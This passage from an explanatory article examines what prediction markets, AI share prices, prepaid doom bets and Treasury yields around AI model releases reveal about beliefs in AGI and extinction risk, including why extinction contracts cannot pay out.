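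| Chance of a singularity each year | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

At a 1% chance, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, partly because their dividends would grow faster and partly because each of those dollars would be worth more. So a high price for AI shares doesn't necessarily mean that investors are optimistic about their own future.

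AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface written without them, Chen lists the remaining faults, including missing citations, small mathematical errors in the treatment of extinction, and a proposition about households' wish to block AI that is wrong as stated. The share prices don't depend on that proposition. A greater limitation is that Chen chose the 25% fall and the other main inputs to illustrate the mechanism, rather than estimating them from data. The paper notes that technology shares have risen faster than the wider market since 2015, but also that earnings growth explains part of this.

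If Chen's value of k applied to Kalshi's contract, the 44% price would correspond to an actual probability of 20%. But the result depends almost entirely on who receives the new income. Chen also considers a world in which households can buy every kind of AI stake, so they share fully in the growth and their consumption rises by 50%. With the same risk aversion, a dollar is worth about a fifth as much to them after the singularity as before, and the 44% price would correspond to an actual probability of 80%.

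| Traders' situation if OpenAI announces AGI | Value of a dollar (k) | Actual probability behind a 44% price |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 25%, risk aversion of 4 | 3.2 | 20% |
| A third poorer, logarithmic utility | 1.5 | 34% |
| No change | 1 | 44% |
| Twice as rich, logarithmic utility | 0.5 | 61% |
| Consumption rises by 50%, risk aversion of 4 | 0.2 | 80% |

The outer rows are too extreme for this contract, because an announcement might change very little. Suppose half of the worlds in which OpenAI announces AGI look like Chen's singularity, and traders' incomes stay the same in the other half. The average k is then about 2.1, and the actual probability is 27% instead of 20%. Loose wording makes the contract a less reliable guide to AGI, and it also shrinks the risk premium because the contract provides worse insurance.

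### Whether the premium matters at these stakes

Few people can be using these contracts as insurance. A worker who wanted to replace one year's income of $50,000 would need 50,000 YES contracts, which cost $22,000 in April 2026. About 16 purchases of that size would equal the total amount traded in Polymarket's 2025 contract.

People who want protection on that scale are better off buying AI shares, which trade in far larger amounts and don't depend on how anyone interprets a press statement. The choice of shares is also growing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had updated the prospectus for its stock market listing, with revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. A listing lets ordinary savers buy the kind of stake that Chen's households can't. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* tracks a real-money futures contract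 on the company's value, which stood at about $1.7 trillion on 18 November 2026.

Speculators whose jobs are at risk could still create a premium without meaning to hedge, but people betting $70 at a time probably ignore the risk to their jobs. For contracts of this size, hedging probably matters less than any of the other distortions. Wording alone moves the Metaculus median by three years, a single trader may be able to move a thin market, and tying up money until 2030 can leave a price several cents wrong, although Kalshi's interest payments reduce that error. Hedging could matter more if the contracts became large enough for workers or investment funds to use.

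Because k should be near 1 on Metaculus, comparing sites could measure the premium directly if the same contract, with the same wording and deadline, traded at the same time for real money on one site and for points or play money on another. The existing forecasts allow only a rougher comparison. Earlier in 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2029 and 50% by February 2033, or about 30% before 2030 if the probability rises steadily between those dates. Compared with Kalshi's 44%, that makes k about 1.8. The later Metaculus forecast implies a chance of about 42% before 2030, which makes k about 1.1. Neither number measures the value of a dollar, because one question is about a set of tests and the other about an announcement, and the forecasts date from different months.

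## Why can a market on human extinction not pay out, and what could replace it?

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether humanity will be extinct by the end of 2099. YES pays only if nobody is left to collect, so a buyer who plans to hold it until settlement should pay nothing for it. NO pays $1 if people survive. A trader who doesn't buy NO will keep the money in something else, such as a government bond, which is also worthless after extinction. The trader therefore needs to compare NO with the bond only in worlds where people survive, which makes NO worth exactly as much as a bond that pays $1 on the same date, whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%.

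The formula for the risk-neutral probability gives the same answer. A dollar has no value to anyone after extinction, so k is zero, which makes q zero for any actual probability below 100%. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show more generally that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about the worlds in which money still has value.

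On an exchange that holds collateral without paying interest, any YES price from zero to 1 − D can therefore persist. For a contract ending in 2099 and a required return of 4% a year, that range is zero to about 94 cents. If the exchange paid full interest, only a price of zero could persist, which would be no more informative.

### What holds the price up

In June 2026, Manifold's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders, according to Accrue, a site that lists Manifold markets. Traders who think 14% is far too high have little reason to push it down, because buying NO at 86 and holding it to the end would return about 16% over 73 years, or 0.2% a year. Traders who think 14% is too low can't profit by holding YES to the end.

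Traders can profit from an extinction contract by reselling it. Someone who buys YES at 14 cents makes money if alarming news lifts the price to 20 cents next month. News about the real risk can therefore move the price, but only because traders expect other traders to react. No final payout corrects the price, so 40 cents could last as well as 14. The highest price that can persist falls as the deadline approaches, to 11 cents with three years left and 4 cents with one, so the contract should get cheaper over time even if the danger is growing.

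*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A comment under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play currency. A poll can still be informative, but these markets count only people who chose to trade and give more weight to those who stake more.

The prices can also contradict each other. A commenter on Manifold was not surprised to find extinction from any cause by 2030 priced below extinction caused by AI. Say the prices were 6 and 10 cents. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy YES in the any-cause market for 6 cents and NO in the AI market for 90, spending 96 cents to get back at least $1. Here the YES contract pays only when its owner is dead, so nobody has a reason to make the trade. One exception, raised in another comment, is that the market counts only biological humans, so holders of YES could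 still collect if everyone had moved their minds into computers.

### The bias in ordinary contracts

Extinction also distorts the price of contracts on events that people could survive. A post on the forum LessWrong explains this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1, which stands for extinction, cancels the bet. Three of the five remaining rolls win, so the contract is worth 60 cents, although the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is 50%.

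Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving before a contract's deadline, and a quarter of the worlds with AGI end before anyone is paid. YES then pays in 30% of worlds and people survive in 90%, so YES is worth 30/90, or 33 cents (leaving out the discount for time and any other effect on the value of money). An analyst can't work out the probability of AGI from this price without already knowing how dangerous AGI is. The price fits a 33% chance of AGI if all the AGI worlds survive, 40% if a quarter of them end, and 50% if half do. A contract on something that makes extinction less likely, such as a halt to AI development, is worth more than its probability because it pays in a larger share of the worlds where people survive.

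The size of the bias depends on timing. A contract that pays within days of an announcement would mostly pay before any catastrophe, so Kalshi's AGI contract should be much less biased than one that settles years after the event. The bias is also small over short periods. The LessWrong post considered a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan during 2025, an event that would have delayed AGI by cutting off the supply of chips. On the post's assumptions, the adjustment raised the contract's value from 9 cents to 9.27 cents.

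### Contracts on smaller disasters

A contract on a disaster that leaves most people alive can pay its winners. Scrooge McDuck set up a series of Manifold markets on AI disasters of different sizes, reasoning that deaths from plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a disaster falls by a fixed proportion each time the death toll doubles. An analyst could use prices for the smaller disasters to estimate how steeply the chance falls, then extend the curve to extinction.

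Extending the curve of probability against death toll as far as extinction requires a lot of confidence in its shape. Suppose prices imply a 10% chance that AI kills at least a million people. Killing everyone would take about 8,000 times as many deaths. The chance of extinction is about 0.1% if the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, and 1.7% if it is inversely proportional to the fifth root.

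AI disasters may not follow such a curve. One Manifold market asks whether, before 2030, AI will kill over 5% of humanity within three months. A comment there objects that most disasters of that size would kill everyone. The market can pay out only in the narrow case where AI kills half a billion people and Manifold still operates. Scrooge McDuck considered the view that AI disasters would jump from a few deaths to eight billion, but thought the arguments too weak to justify abandoning the usual pattern. This disagreement is about how AI would behave, so prices for small disasters can't settle it. A price on a disaster that kills 5% of humanity would also carry a large risk premium, since the survivors would probably be much poorer.

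### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasting sites that don't use trading have the same problem if they score forecasts against the outcome. Anyone alive to see their score will have done best by giving extinction a probability of zero. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* therefore half-jokingly advises giving Metaculus's extinction question the lowest possible probability. jzima's question (2017) on extinction from any cause by 2100 stood at 1% in November 2025. The median on lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) was 2% in October 2025, from 76 forecasters. Manifold's 14% is seven times as high, for a slightly narrower event. Neither site rewards anyone for getting the number right.

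One alternative is to settle a market by polling experts who are alive later. In another Manifold market, traders predict how high experts polled in 2100 will think people in 2023 should have rated the risk from AI. The 17 traders put the answer at 38% in September 2025. But the experts will all live in a world that survived, and they will probably judge the danger partly by that fact.

Reciprocal scoring can pay forecasters within weeks, without waiting to see whether humans go extinct. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to think carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the probability themselves. But a forecaster who has good private reasons to say 20%, and expects the other group's median to be 2%, can expect to earn more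 by saying 2%. The method rewards careful work on evidence that everyone can see, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet on the end of the world with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

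The probability of doom that the terms seem to imply depends on the discount rate. To someone who discounts future money at 2% a year above inflation, $200 in 13 years is worth about $155 today. Taking $100 now in exchange for that debt makes sense only if the chance of having to repay is below 65%, which means a chance of doom above 35%. At a discount rate of 5.5%, the $200 is worth $100 today, so the bet is fair even if doom is impossible.

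However, if Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2%, the 35% is uninformative. He would have owed a bank $129 in 2030 instead of owing Caplan $200, and the bank couldn't have collected after extinction either. The loan beats the bet at every probability of doom. The probability doesn't matter on Caplan's side either, because extinction would also wipe out the other investments he was comparing the bet with. He called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan.

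Yudkowsky added that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of his beliefs. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning record to help the world survive.

A prepaid bet is more informative when the pessimist can't borrow more cheaply. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes one from 2024. Colbourn's opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 21% a year. When commenters told him that a loan would be cheaper, he replied that banks had turned him down because he had no steady income, and that loans secured on cryptocurrency cost about 10%. He also said that his main motive was to show how seriously he took the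 risk, so we can't infer his probability of doom even from this rate.

Colbourn has since accepted a similar bet from Caplan, who describes it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid $250 and is due $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. He would double his money in under four years, compared with 13 years in the bet with Yudkowsky.

Larger bets would need some guarantee of repayment. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but had been told that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Locking up the repayment in advance would protect the optimist, but the pessimist would then have to set aside more money than the bet brought in, which would defeat their purpose in betting.

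### Long-term interest rates

The forum post *Betting on bad futures* treats all lending as this kind of bet, in which people who expect the world to end soon should borrow and people who don't should lend to them. If enough people acted on a fear of extinction, interest rates would rise. Government bond prices could then reflect that fear, even though the price of an extinction contract can't, because a bond's price compares money later with money now, and money now is useful to everyone.

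Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that rapid growth would raise rates too. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In a standard model, leaving out uncertainty, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + x + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption and γ is risk aversion. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by two points, and one extra point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one. A two-point rise could therefore mean slightly faster growth or a frightening increase in the risk of extinction, and the rate alone can't show which.

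Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI capable of transforming the economy was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Long-term US Treasury yields have since reached multiyear highs, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), but that doesn't show investors have changed their minds about AGI. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) blame heavy borrowing by AI companies, which compete with the government for the same investors.

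### Bond yields when new models come out

Changes in yields around AI news are easier to interpret than their level. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

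Thirty releases is a small sample, and many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls in yields with those around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which meant leaving out releases after early July 2025. They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate the 17 releases around which the expected date of AGI moved earlier from the 13 around which it moved later. The table gives the probability of changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. The windows are in trading days on each side of the release.

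| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AGI forecast moved closer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| AGI forecast moved away | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for releases that brought AGI closer, and weak elsewhere. Removing any one release changes little, but removing certain sets of two or three makes the result for the "closer" group statistically insignificant.

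In the standard model with γ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the drop in the yearly chance would total 2.9 points, which is hard to believe because the chance would have had to start at least that high.

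The payout argument can also be used to test whether extreme outcomes are the whole explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone should not affect the ratio of their prices when they mature on the same date. But for maturities of nine years or more, the ratio rose around releases, so something else must have changed too, possibly investors' expectations of inflation.

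Several economists have suggested how good news about AI could lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate can fall almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer and save more. Chen's model of AI shares as insurance relies on a similar split. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss an account by Ricardo Caballero, in which AI makes wealthy households even richer and they save much of the gain.

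Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), argue instead that growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy but much government spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, found that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days. Only a small improvement in expected growth would be needed to explain that fall. The argument depends on Congress not giving the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

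If investors had come to see US debt as safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year yields fell, but they found no strong pattern in the cost of insuring five-year debt. This is some evidence against the fiscal explanation.

None of these accounts clearly explains why yields didn't rise when a release pushed the AGI forecast back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points on average around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the releases that brought the AGI forecast closer. Most of that difference comes from a few releases in 2022 and 2023, because that chance was already above 95% by late 2023.
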